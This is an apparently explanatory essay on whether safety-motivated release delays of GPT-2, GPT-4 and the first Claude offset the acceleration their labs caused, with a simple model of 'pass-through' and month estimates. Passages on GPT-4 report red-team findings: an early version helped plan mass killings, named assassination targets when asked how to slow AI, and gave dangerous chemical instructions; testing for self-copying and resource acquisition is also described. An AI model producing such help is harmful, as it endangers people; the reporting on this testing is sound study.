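# Do release delays by safety-concerned AI labs offset the acceleration they caused?

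## What does it mean to set a release delay against acceleration?

People who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm founded or staffed several of the companies that build it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has spoken of the danger since its founding in 2015. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began in 2021, when some OpenAI staff left to start a company with a more explicit commitment to safety. Both companies (often called labs) have at times kept a working model from the public for months, citing safety. Both also did a great deal to accelerate AI development to its present pace. The question is how much of that acceleration, if any, the delays offset.

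Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reports that in 2019 several members of what became the company's founding team developed scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they are made larger and trained on more data. Partly because of this result, the team led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model (a system that learns to produce text by predicting it). The same document says that Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that many people in AI safety saw the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that the company would put safety above money, while some critics argued that building such powerful models at all increases dangerous competitive pressure.

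A lab can deserve both blame for accelerating AI and credit for delaying a release, but the two are hard to weigh against each other because they measure different things. A release delay is the time between the day the lab could have released a model and the day it did. Acceleration is how much earlier AI reaches some very high level of capability than it otherwise would have. A six-month delay may offset much less than six months of acceleration, and most of the work in comparing them is estimating how much acceleration a given delay offsets.

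### Why some people count speed as a harm

People worry about faster AI progress because it leaves less time to prepare. Researchers do not yet know how to make very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend, a problem they call alignment, and laws and institutions change slowly. People in the field use "timelines" to mean how long it will take until AI of some stated, very high capability exists, so faster progress means shorter timelines.

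Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, illustrated the point with figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In 2022 its forecasters expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which cut the expected time for alignment research from roughly twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and the change in their forecast cannot show how much any one lab contributed. But it does illustrate how a harmless chatbot can still reduce the time researchers expected to have.

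Some labs and their employees now say something similar. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

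Others reject the premise that delay is good. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that delay would withhold medical and economic gains from people alive today and do little to reduce the risk, since technologies mostly become safer through wide use. If he is right, a lab deserves no credit for slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. One can still estimate the size of a delay without first settling its value.

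### From training to public release

What a delay can slow depends on when in a model's life it happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides that life into stages. The most expensive is usually pre-training, in which developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, because developers have so far trained it mainly to predict its data.

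Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes further training on chosen examples of good work and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF's usual form, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score well with the second. After many rounds, the model gives the kind of answer that people rate highly. This tends to make it more helpful and less offensive, but highly rated answers can still be false or unsafe.

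RLHF also shows why safety work and acceleration are difficult to separate, since a model that follows instructions is easier both to control and to sell. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate over whether developing RLHF "really" was safety research, and says it was.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. By then their own staff may already be using the model. Apollo Research (2025), which studies the risks of advanced AI, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. A lab may next give access to a few outside partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Public release comes last, if it happens at all. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model for the whole of its working life without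 ever offering it to anyone else.

| Step | What happens | During a release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns from very large amounts of data | Finished for the held model; can go on for its successors |
| Post-training | Developers turn the base model into a usable assistant | Can go on |
| Testing | Staff and outside testers look for faults and dangerous abilities | Goes on, and is often the stated reason for the hold |
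| Internal use | The lab's staff work with the model, including on AI research | Goes on unless the lab restricts this too |
| Limited access | Selected partners use the model | Can go on |
| Public release | Anyone eligible can use the model or, for some models, download it | Stops |

So the only step that a release delay necessarily stops is the last one, public release. That step does contribute to further AI progress, because it brings in revenue, publicity and evidence of how people use the model, and it gives competitors access to the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post, says that competitors can use the model to automate some of their own research and can train their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The post describes this acceleration of competitors as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but still advises labs against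 delaying a release unless they also slow development and internal use.

That advice is based on the rows of the table in which work continues. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public deployment, because a lab that uses its best model to improve its training methods is already helping to determine which systems exist next, and when. This contribution can be large. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. A hold that lets such work continue is very different from a development pause, in which a lab stops or slows the training of models. Anthropic's June 2026 statement was about development.

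### Nominal delay and net delay

Suppose a lab finishes a model and delays its release by six months. Two months into the delay, a rival releases a similar model. The first lab continues its research throughout the six months, and its staff use the unreleased model the whole time.

The nominal delay is six months, the calendar length of the hold. The net delay is how much later advanced AI arrives because of it:

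net delay = arrival date with the hold − arrival date without the hold

The second date belongs to a world in which the lab released the model at once. Such a comparison world is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every figure for net delay is an estimate. Dividing the net delay by the nominal delay gives the pass-through, the share of each month's hold that becomes a month's slower progress:

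pass-through = net delay ÷ nominal delay

If the rivals together account for half of all progress in the field, and access to the held model would make them 10% faster (both figures are invented), we can estimate the delay. The rivals go without the model for two months, since after that they can use the similar one. In that time they lose 0.2 months' worth of work. Because they are half of the field, the field loses 0.1 months, or about three days. Dividing that by the six-month hold gives a pass-through of less than 2%. At that rate, a lab that had brought advanced AI forward by one month would need ten such holds, or five years of nominal delay, to offset it.

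The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If no rival had a similar model for the full six months, the net delay would triple, to about nine days. But competitors tend to arrive quickly. Alexander noted in 2023 that several companies had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The delay would be much longer if the first lab also stopped its research for the six months. If that lab supplies the other half of the field's progress, the field would lose about three months, and the pass-through would rise to roughly one half.

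Later events can shrink any of these figures. Money, computing power and unused ideas may build up during a delay and then produce a burst of faster progress, called catch-up or overhang. If catch-up recovered half of the lost progress, the three days in the first version would become a day and a half. The net delay could even be negative, for instance if the rival heard about the withheld model and sped up its own work to get ahead.

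### What counts as an offset

A release delay has to pass three tests to count as an offset to acceleration, and some delays don't pass them.

1. The model was ready. The lab had a version that it could have released, and chose not to. Months spent turning a base model into a usable product are part of making it. The line is often blurred, because developers alternate between testing and further training, and there may be no single day on which the model became fit for release.

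2. The hold would not have happened anyway for commercial or technical reasons. Some wait is normal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the usual internal period for the models behind the major AI products at months, and Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, put it at weeks or months. Only the time beyond what the lab would have taken without its safety concerns belongs in the account. Labs can also have selfish reasons to withhold a model. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected them to keep their strongest models back because these cost too much to serve and because competitors could distil them, and to sell cheaper derivatives instead.

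3. The hold slowed something that matters. Here that means progress towards the very capable AI whose arrival date is at issue. A later launch of a consumer product may have no bearing on that date. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists eleven routes to slower AI, from persuading researchers to stop to restricting the supply of computing power. The closest to a release delay is a lab's choice of policies that slow other labs, such as sharing less helpful research. A hold that works by this route needs rivals who would have learned something from the release and who could not soon have learned it elsewhere.

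The second test is probably the hardest for outsiders to apply. It depends on what a company would have done with different motives, and the people who know most about that have an interest in the answer. When safety and commercial reasons coincide, even a sincere safety decision may have changed nothing. A hold that passes all three tests counts only for its net delay, however long it lasted.

The argument centers on three cases. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions and leaving time between releases to study their effects. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic kept its first Claude private in 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "probably the world gained a few months" from that decision, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic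 had Claude before ChatGPT*.

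## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 slow down?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months later. The delay is unusually easy to study because OpenAI published updates during it and several outsiders wrote about their attempts to reproduce the model.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT. It had more than ten times the parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on more than ten times the data. It could write a page of coherent prose, though this often took a few tries, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

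OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2. In February it released only the smallest and gave no schedule for the rest, but promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company moved to a "staged release" only in May, when it published the second size. OpenAI completed the release in November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

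| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | None |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Under 3 months |
| August | 774 million | 50% | About 6 months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Almost 9 months |

Some outsiders did not have to wait that long. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research.

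### A hold aimed at misuse

OpenAI said it staged the release because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not say that AI was moving too fast. Its announcement mentions the pace of AI only to present a slowdown as a drawback. OpenAI wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing the whole field, because the techniques were so central to it. Even The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision at the time, presented care over releases as the only sustainable path to progress in AI research.

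Withholding a model can slow research even if nobody intends it to, but OpenAI's motive did shape what it withheld. Keeping the finished model private is enough to hinder spammers, who have no interest in training their own. A rival lab can train its own, so to slow it down, OpenAI would have had to keep secret how GPT-2 worked and how well it performed, and it published both on the first day.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it believed that a staged release would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. This aim was modest, and it can be checked against what happened.

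### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Four research groups studied the model during the hold, according to OpenAI's August update. Cornell University examined how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject.

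The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a real propagandist would. By November the researchers had compared the model sizes, and OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The largest model scored so little above the 774-million one that OpenAI became more willing to release it.

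OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but it had estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At lower accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones.

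The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI, however, saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The apparent absence of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

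In its technical report on the process, OpenAI concluded that both the staging and the partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. The nine months did produce real benefits, but these came from preparing for misuse and would have been just as valuable if AI had advanced at exactly the same speed.

### How long others went without the model

Other groups began building similar models within months.

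| Group | Date in 2019 | What it built | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | May | GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2 | Only the smaller versions |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | A 1.5-billion-parameter copy, much weaker than the original | Smaller models only |
| AI21 Labs, a startup | August | HAIM, a text generator | Only a 345-million-parameter version |
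| NVIDIA, the chip maker | By August | A GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters | OpenAI's August update lists no release |
| Brown University | Late August | A 1.5-billion-parameter copy with similar performance | The full model |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI noted that such conversations were awkward to arrange and involved companies' private systems, so the true number may have been higher.

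Leahy's attempt shows that the barrier to replicating GPT-2 was low but real. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, while Google provided the main computing power for free. He had never worked with this type of model. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he guessed at several settings, such as how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) changed over time. His copy had the right number of parameters, but it was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of the episode on the forum LessWrong.

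The Brown team succeeded two months later. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling replicated GPT-2. They adapted the GROVER code and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done. On most datasets, their model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided, and made the model public.

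Anyone who wanted a public model of GPT-2's full size and roughly its quality had to wait a little over six months, from mid-February to late August. OpenAI withheld its own full-size model for another ten or eleven weeks, but this kept very little from anyone. OpenAI more or less acknowledged this in November, when it said that larger models had come out since August and that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

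Well-equipped labs had an even shorter wait because they could train their own models. The $50,000 cost was small for a company like Google or NVIDIA, and the GROVER team had a comparable model within three months. A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore three months for the labs best placed to advance the field and six months for everyone else.

### What OpenAI published at once

OpenAI withheld the weights (the final parameter values needed to run the model), the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text from it. In the announcement, OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 beat previous records on several language tests without any training for them, and said it expected further gains from more computing power and data.

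For a competitor, that last part was probably more useful than the weights. The next model in the series, GPT-3, used almost the same design. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who could think of only one change to the model itself, which was that GPT-3 could process twice as much text at a time. A rival that read the GPT-2 paper in February 2019 therefore already had most of the design for GPT-3. It still needed the money, the data and the conviction that a much larger model would be worth building.

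The missing details made replication somewhat harder. Leahy had to guess at settings, and the Brown team asked OpenAI for clarifications several times without success. These gaps delayed copies of GPT-2 by months at most, and they did not hide the more important lesson that making the model larger had worked. The later estimate of pass-through addresses how much such gaps slow replication in general.

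### Did the hold attract more attention than it removed?

Critics in 2019 accused OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demo while withholding the model from researchers. An open letter published in The Gradient at the time, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, said that OpenAI had produced impressive results before, and that the online debate and the headlines about research "too dangerous to release" came instead from its refusal to publish everything. The charge persisted into 2026, when Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, used GPT-2 to argue that investors who hear a company call its AI dangerous will conclude that it is powerful.

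If withholding GPT-2 made it famous, it may have drawn competitors towards the approach that OpenAI was being careful with. The blogger dynomight illustrates the general argument with the Romans, who never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to. If they had found a chest labelled as gold from an Atlantic island, they would soon have learned to build better ships. Similarly, a lab that demonstrates a new ability shows everyone else that the investment is worthwhile, which helps them more than secret details would. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later made a similar point in *Import AI 377* about a voice-cloning system that Microsoft described but did not release. He wrote that a technology sometimes spreads less because the original work is distributed than because people see that it can be done.

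The reaction to GPT-3 suggests that the effect on other labs was limited. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The writer Gwern recalls that it appeared without fanfare and that many people scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. Researchers who had learned the lesson of GPT-2 fifteen months earlier would be unlikely to react that way. Gwern says opinion shifted over the next six months, after people saw what GPT-3 could write.

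This evidence is one observer's recollection of the general mood. A few organisations, including NVIDIA, did scale up quickly. But researchers were already training ever larger language models before GPT-2, as noted in the open letter, so NVIDIA might have built its model anyway.

Whether the hold accelerated AI also depends on what it is compared with. If OpenAI had released everything in February, rival labs would have read the same paper and seen the same results, so the hold can be blamed only for the extra publicity. Much of that publicity reached journalists and the public, who were not going to train language models. A lab trying to slow its competitors would have said nothing, and they would have learned nothing from it. Compared with that silence, the announcement almost certainly accelerated AI, whatever OpenAI did with the weights.

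### OpenAI's own pace

A release delay could also slow the lab that imposes it, for example by occupying its staff, but there is little sign that this happened at OpenAI. The company had the full GPT-2 throughout the staged release, and its staff worked on scaling laws that same year.

The staged release of GPT-2 does not appear to have slowed OpenAI's own scaling. OpenAI published the original GPT in June 2018 and announced GPT-2, which was more than ten times larger, about eight months later. GPT-3 came fifteen months after that and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Growing tenfold every eight months would have made it about 75 times larger, so by this rough comparison OpenAI scaled at least as fast after GPT-2 as before it. However, two intervals cannot establish a trend, and OpenAI might have moved even faster without the staged release.

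### The norm as a separate benefit

Several groups followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large version of GPT-2, and the GROVER team and AI21 Labs also withheld their largest models. Leahy planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. OpenAI staff spoke with him for an hour but did not persuade him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then convinced him that GPT-2 mattered less than the habits the field would have when someone built a truly dangerous model. Leahy concluded that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule, even if their concerns turn out to be wrong.

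One commenter on LessWrong called Leahy's decision to withhold his copy purely symbolic, since the copy barely worked. Leahy conceded in his *Addendum* that releasing it would have had much less impact than releasing the original, but thought it might still have helped someone build a better one. The restraint lasted only until one capable team disagreed. The Brown researchers released their model because they thought that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that secrecy offered little protection, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

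The idea of staged release persisted after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model during a staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the method remained controversial but still had supporters, and gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

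The precedent may also have made later caution harder to defend. In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" that rested on an outdated view of how advanced AI would arrive. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, rejected this. Brundage said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as the company now recommended. He also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone showed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a more rueful retrospective by Clark, who says that one can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

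### What the case can be credited with

The worked example in the previous section assumed that rivals account for half of all progress and that access to the withheld model would make them 10% faster. Under the same assumptions, withholding GPT-2 for three months would slow the field by four or five days, and withholding it for six months would slow it by about nine.

Even these figures are probably too high. GPT-2 could not do useful research or programming, so having it would not have sped up a lab's work the way a modern model does. It was useful to researchers mainly as something to study and build on, and they could do much of that with the smaller versions. If access would have made rivals only 1% faster, the six-month wait delayed the field by less than a day. The effect of the extra publicity must be subtracted from that, and it could easily have sped the field up by a day or more.

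The staged release therefore slowed AI development by somewhere between nothing and a few days. It gave people more time than that to study misuse, though the misuse it was meant to prevent did not visibly occur. If the precedent made OpenAI or others more willing to hold back later models, the GPT-2 release contributed to those delays too, but those months are already counted under the later models.

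## How much of GPT-4's wait before release was a safety delay?

OpenAI named faster AI progress as one of its concerns about GPT-4, but for much of the wait it may not have had a product to release. GPT-2 was already finished when OpenAI withheld it, but the company said nothing then about wanting to slow AI down.

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Most of the post-training took place between those dates, so a good part of the wait went into ordinary development.

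### Six, seven or eight months

OpenAI has given more than one figure for the length of this period. It said in its launch post, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day, that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and it repeated that figure on its product page. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the figure as "more than 6 months". The time from the end of training to release was between six and a half and seven and a half months, depending on the day in August when training ended.

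The eight-month figure comes from an earlier version of the system card. The current version changes "eight" to "six" and adds a footnote explaining that some safety work began even earlier, such as tests of earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The original eight months may have included that work, or OpenAI may have counted every month from August to March.

These differences matter less than the fact that all the figures measure how long OpenAI worked on GPT-4, not how long it held back a version it could have released.

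### The forecast that more delay would help

In a short section of the system card on acceleration, OpenAI wrote that it worried about a race between developers, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. It called these dangers "acceleration risk" and gave them as one reason for its six months of work before the launch. A footnote quotes the company's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

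OpenAI also recruited forecasters, whose expertise it judged by their track record in forecasting competitions, to predict how the launch itself would affect this risk. They considered how changes to the release's timing, communication strategy and sales method might affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including a further six months' delay and a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

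OpenAI published the direction of these effects but not their size. It did not name the forecasters, say how many there were or list the indicators. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds only a credit to four staff members for "acceleration forecasting". Readers cannot tell whether the forecasters thought another six months of delay would postpone advanced AI by a day or by a few months. It is also unclear whether the prediction was about timelines, since acceleration risk also covered safety standards and norms. OpenAI described the approach as experimental.

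OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months and did not explain why. It gave a partial reason for doubting the other recommendation, which was to communicate more quietly. Recent launches (presumably ChatGPT's) had taught it that quiet communication achieves little when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. The GPT-4 launch was not especially quiet. OpenAI released a video demonstration and announced that the model had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

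The forecast is still useful evidence that withholding a model can slow something down, but it concerned months that OpenAI chose not to wait, so those months don't count toward the actual delay. In a second study with a similar result, OpenAI looked at how GPT-4 might affect international stability and found that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI also withheld help from rivals by leaving the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, which cites both competition and safety as reasons. With GPT-2, the company had published the method and withheld the weights. Secrecy about the method continues to hinder imitators after the release, so it may have slowed them more than the wait did. But it is not a release delay, and OpenAI might have kept the method secret for competitive reasons alone.

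### Safety work and product work

OpenAI did many kinds of work on GPT-4 between August and March. The second column of the table is a judgement about which of these a company less worried about safety would have done anyway.

| Work on GPT-4 before release | Needed without special concern for safety? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning it to follow instructions and hold a conversation | Yes |
| Reducing false statements | Yes |
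| Letting it handle longer texts and improving its problem-solving | Yes |
| Training it to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones | Mostly |
| Writing usage policies and building software to detect misuse | Partly |
| Testing by more than 50 outside experts | Partly |
| Testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources | No |
| Forecasting acceleration and studying international stability | No |

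The middle rows are hard to divide between safety work and product work, as the training on refusals shows. According to the technical report, an early version of GPT-4 gave general steps for making a bomb but would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI corrected the first fault, a safety problem, and the second, a product problem, in the same training runs. Staff wrote a rubric that listed types of response, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or an answer with forbidden content. A copy of GPT-4 then sorted the model's answers into these types. Training rewarded the model for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for giving helpful answers to those it knew to be safe.

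The work that clearly served safety probably did little to delay the launch. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found that they could not do so effectively. The center did not have access to the final version and could not fine-tune the versions it tested. OpenAI acknowledged that the center would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that testing, so the schedule cannot have depended on completing it.

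Outside testing generally ran alongside development. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August, when fine-tuning had barely started, and they worked on early versions while the company built later ones. Such testing adds months only if it uncovers problems that take extra time to fix. Testers did find problems, such as getting the model to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and OpenAI collected more training data to make it refuse. OpenAI has not published how long such fixes took or whether the other work would have finished sooner without them.

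OpenAI was also still making the model more capable. According to the system card, the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It had tested similar versions earlier, so this does not prove that GPT-4 became good enough only in March. But the exact model that customers received was not already finished in August.

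OpenAI's published results do not establish how much the extra time improved safety, either. The launch version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the previous model, to respond to requests for forbidden content. A comparison with GPT-4 as it stood in, say, December would have shown how much safer the model became in the last few months before release.

### Could OpenAI have released GPT-4 in 2022?

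John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the reinforcement learning work on GPT-4, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the first versions trained to follow instructions were not quite ready for the public. He said they excited everyone at the company and occasionally gave amazing answers, but they also made things up a lot and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged" text. The team later combined the instruction data with data from its separate chat work, which gave the model a more coherent personality and a better sense of its own limits.

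On this account, the assistant that OpenAI launched in March did not exist in the autumn. Test results are consistent with this. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. OpenAI reports that its work on false statements raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Some of the data for that work came from ChatGPT users who had flagged wrong answers, and OpenAI could not have collected that data at scale before ChatGPT launched at the end of November. Even outside experts found the base model hard to test, so OpenAI gave them fine-tuned versions.

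The best evidence on the other side comes from Nathan Labenz, a customer who spent two months testing one of those versions. He discusses the tests in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast episode recorded two weeks after the launch. His company, Waymark, helps businesses make video adverts. Earlier models had struggled to write a usable script even with examples, but GPT-4 could do it from instructions alone. When he asked for opening lines for children's stories with exactly seven words each, it wrote them correctly. He also re-enacted past visits to doctors, a dentist and a lawyer, and the model's advice largely matched what the professionals had told him.

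Labenz concluded that OpenAI had "sat on" a finished model for six months. He thought the early version was as useful for good purposes as the released one, and perhaps slightly more so, since training a model to refuse some requests can make it a little worse at others. The technical report partly supports him, because the base model did about as well on average as the fine-tuned one on multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the underlying ability was therefore there in August.

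But the version Labenz tested would also help with anything, including planning mass killings over many rounds of conversation. When he asked how one person could slow AI progress, its answers eventually included assassinations and the names of possible targets. Labenz urged OpenAI to do ten times as much safety work as it had planned, and staff told the testers that the company would carry out a proper review before launching. This supports the view that OpenAI would have waited to some extent even with a commercially attractive model.

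Labenz and Schulman both describe a brilliant model that made things up and behaved badly. They disagree mainly about whether it was a finished product, which depends on the customer. In 2022, OpenAI sold its models mostly to developers, who reached them through an API (a connection for building a model into other software) and were used to working with flawed models. Some would gladly have paid for GPT-4 in November. A consumer assistant needed more work, and even Labenz thinks no company could have put the raw model in front of its customers. Commercial caution alone would therefore have delayed a broad release by some time.

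OpenAI also told testers little about its plans, and he did not know what work remained on reliability, speed or cost. His account is strong evidence of what the early model could do, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI held it back.

### What reached the public during the wait

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of the model since the preview opened. Members of the public were therefore already using a version of GPT-4 during the last five weeks of the wait.

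Some of them had strange conversations. In one widely shared exchange, Bing generated replies calling the user a bad user and itself a good chatbot. This supports Schulman's account, since a version that a large company had prepared for release was still erratic in February. But Microsoft had done its own work on the chatbot, and OpenAI may have had a better-behaved version by then. Microsoft was also willing to launch GPT-4 in that condition, which is the closest we have to an example of what OpenAI might have done with less caution.

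OpenAI's partner Microsoft made the delay less effective at slowing rivals by previewing GPT-4 in Bing. Competitors could study Bing's answers from February, although they could not see how the model worked and would not learn much about that from the March release either. GPT-2's delay had lost much of its effect because other groups built similar models, but no competitor released an equal of GPT-4 during the wait.

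ChatGPT had an earlier and larger effect. OpenAI launched it with GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022, while it was still preparing GPT-4. Labenz infers that OpenAI partly wanted to learn from misuse of a weaker model first, though nobody there told him so. Whatever the reason, rivals and investors saw a convincing chatbot three and a half months before GPT-4 came out, so companies already had reason to spend more on language models in December.

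This limits what the hold could achieve. It kept the stronger model from the public, but for most of that time OpenAI was drawing more attention to language models than any company had before. Any credit for delaying GPT-4 must be weighed against how much ChatGPT accelerated timelines.

### How many months count

The safety delay is the time OpenAI held back a usable GPT-4 out of worry, whether about racing between labs or about the model giving out bomb recipes. Its length depends on when a less cautious OpenAI would have launched.

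| What a less cautious OpenAI would have done | Release date | Delay due to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the same product, with no time saved | 14 March 2023 | None |
| Launched when Microsoft launched Bing | 7 February 2023 | 5 weeks |
| Launched an early chat version around the new year | About 1 January 2023 | About 2.5 months |
| Used GPT-4 for ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 3.5 months |
| Sold the early version to developers after a two-month preview | Early November 2022 | More than 4 months |

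The Bing date has the firmest basis because a company actually launched then. It is probably a little late as an estimate, since Microsoft also had to connect the model to its search engine, and a plain chatbot of similar quality may have been possible some weeks earlier. The November dates are harder to believe because OpenAI would have had to sell a model that would help plan attacks, and a scandal over that would have hurt its business even if nobody at the company had worried about catastrophe. The zero in the first row is also possible, but only if none of the repairs prompted by testing took any extra time.

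A reasonable estimate of the safety delay is one to three months, with two as the best single guess. Even three months is less than half of the seven months between the end of training and the release. The rest of that time went to turning a base model into a product.

In the worked example at the start, two months without the model slowed the field by about three days. That figure is probably too high for GPT-4, because access to it is unlikely to have made rivals 10% faster and they had a partial view of it through Bing for five weeks.

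## How much time did holding back Claude in 2022 buy?

Anthropic already had a chatbot, Claude, when ChatGPT drew rivals and investors into language models. If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-2022, that rush might have started months earlier. Holding Claude back could therefore have delayed when investors, large companies and ordinary people saw what language models could do, a much bigger effect than delaying rivals' access to one model.

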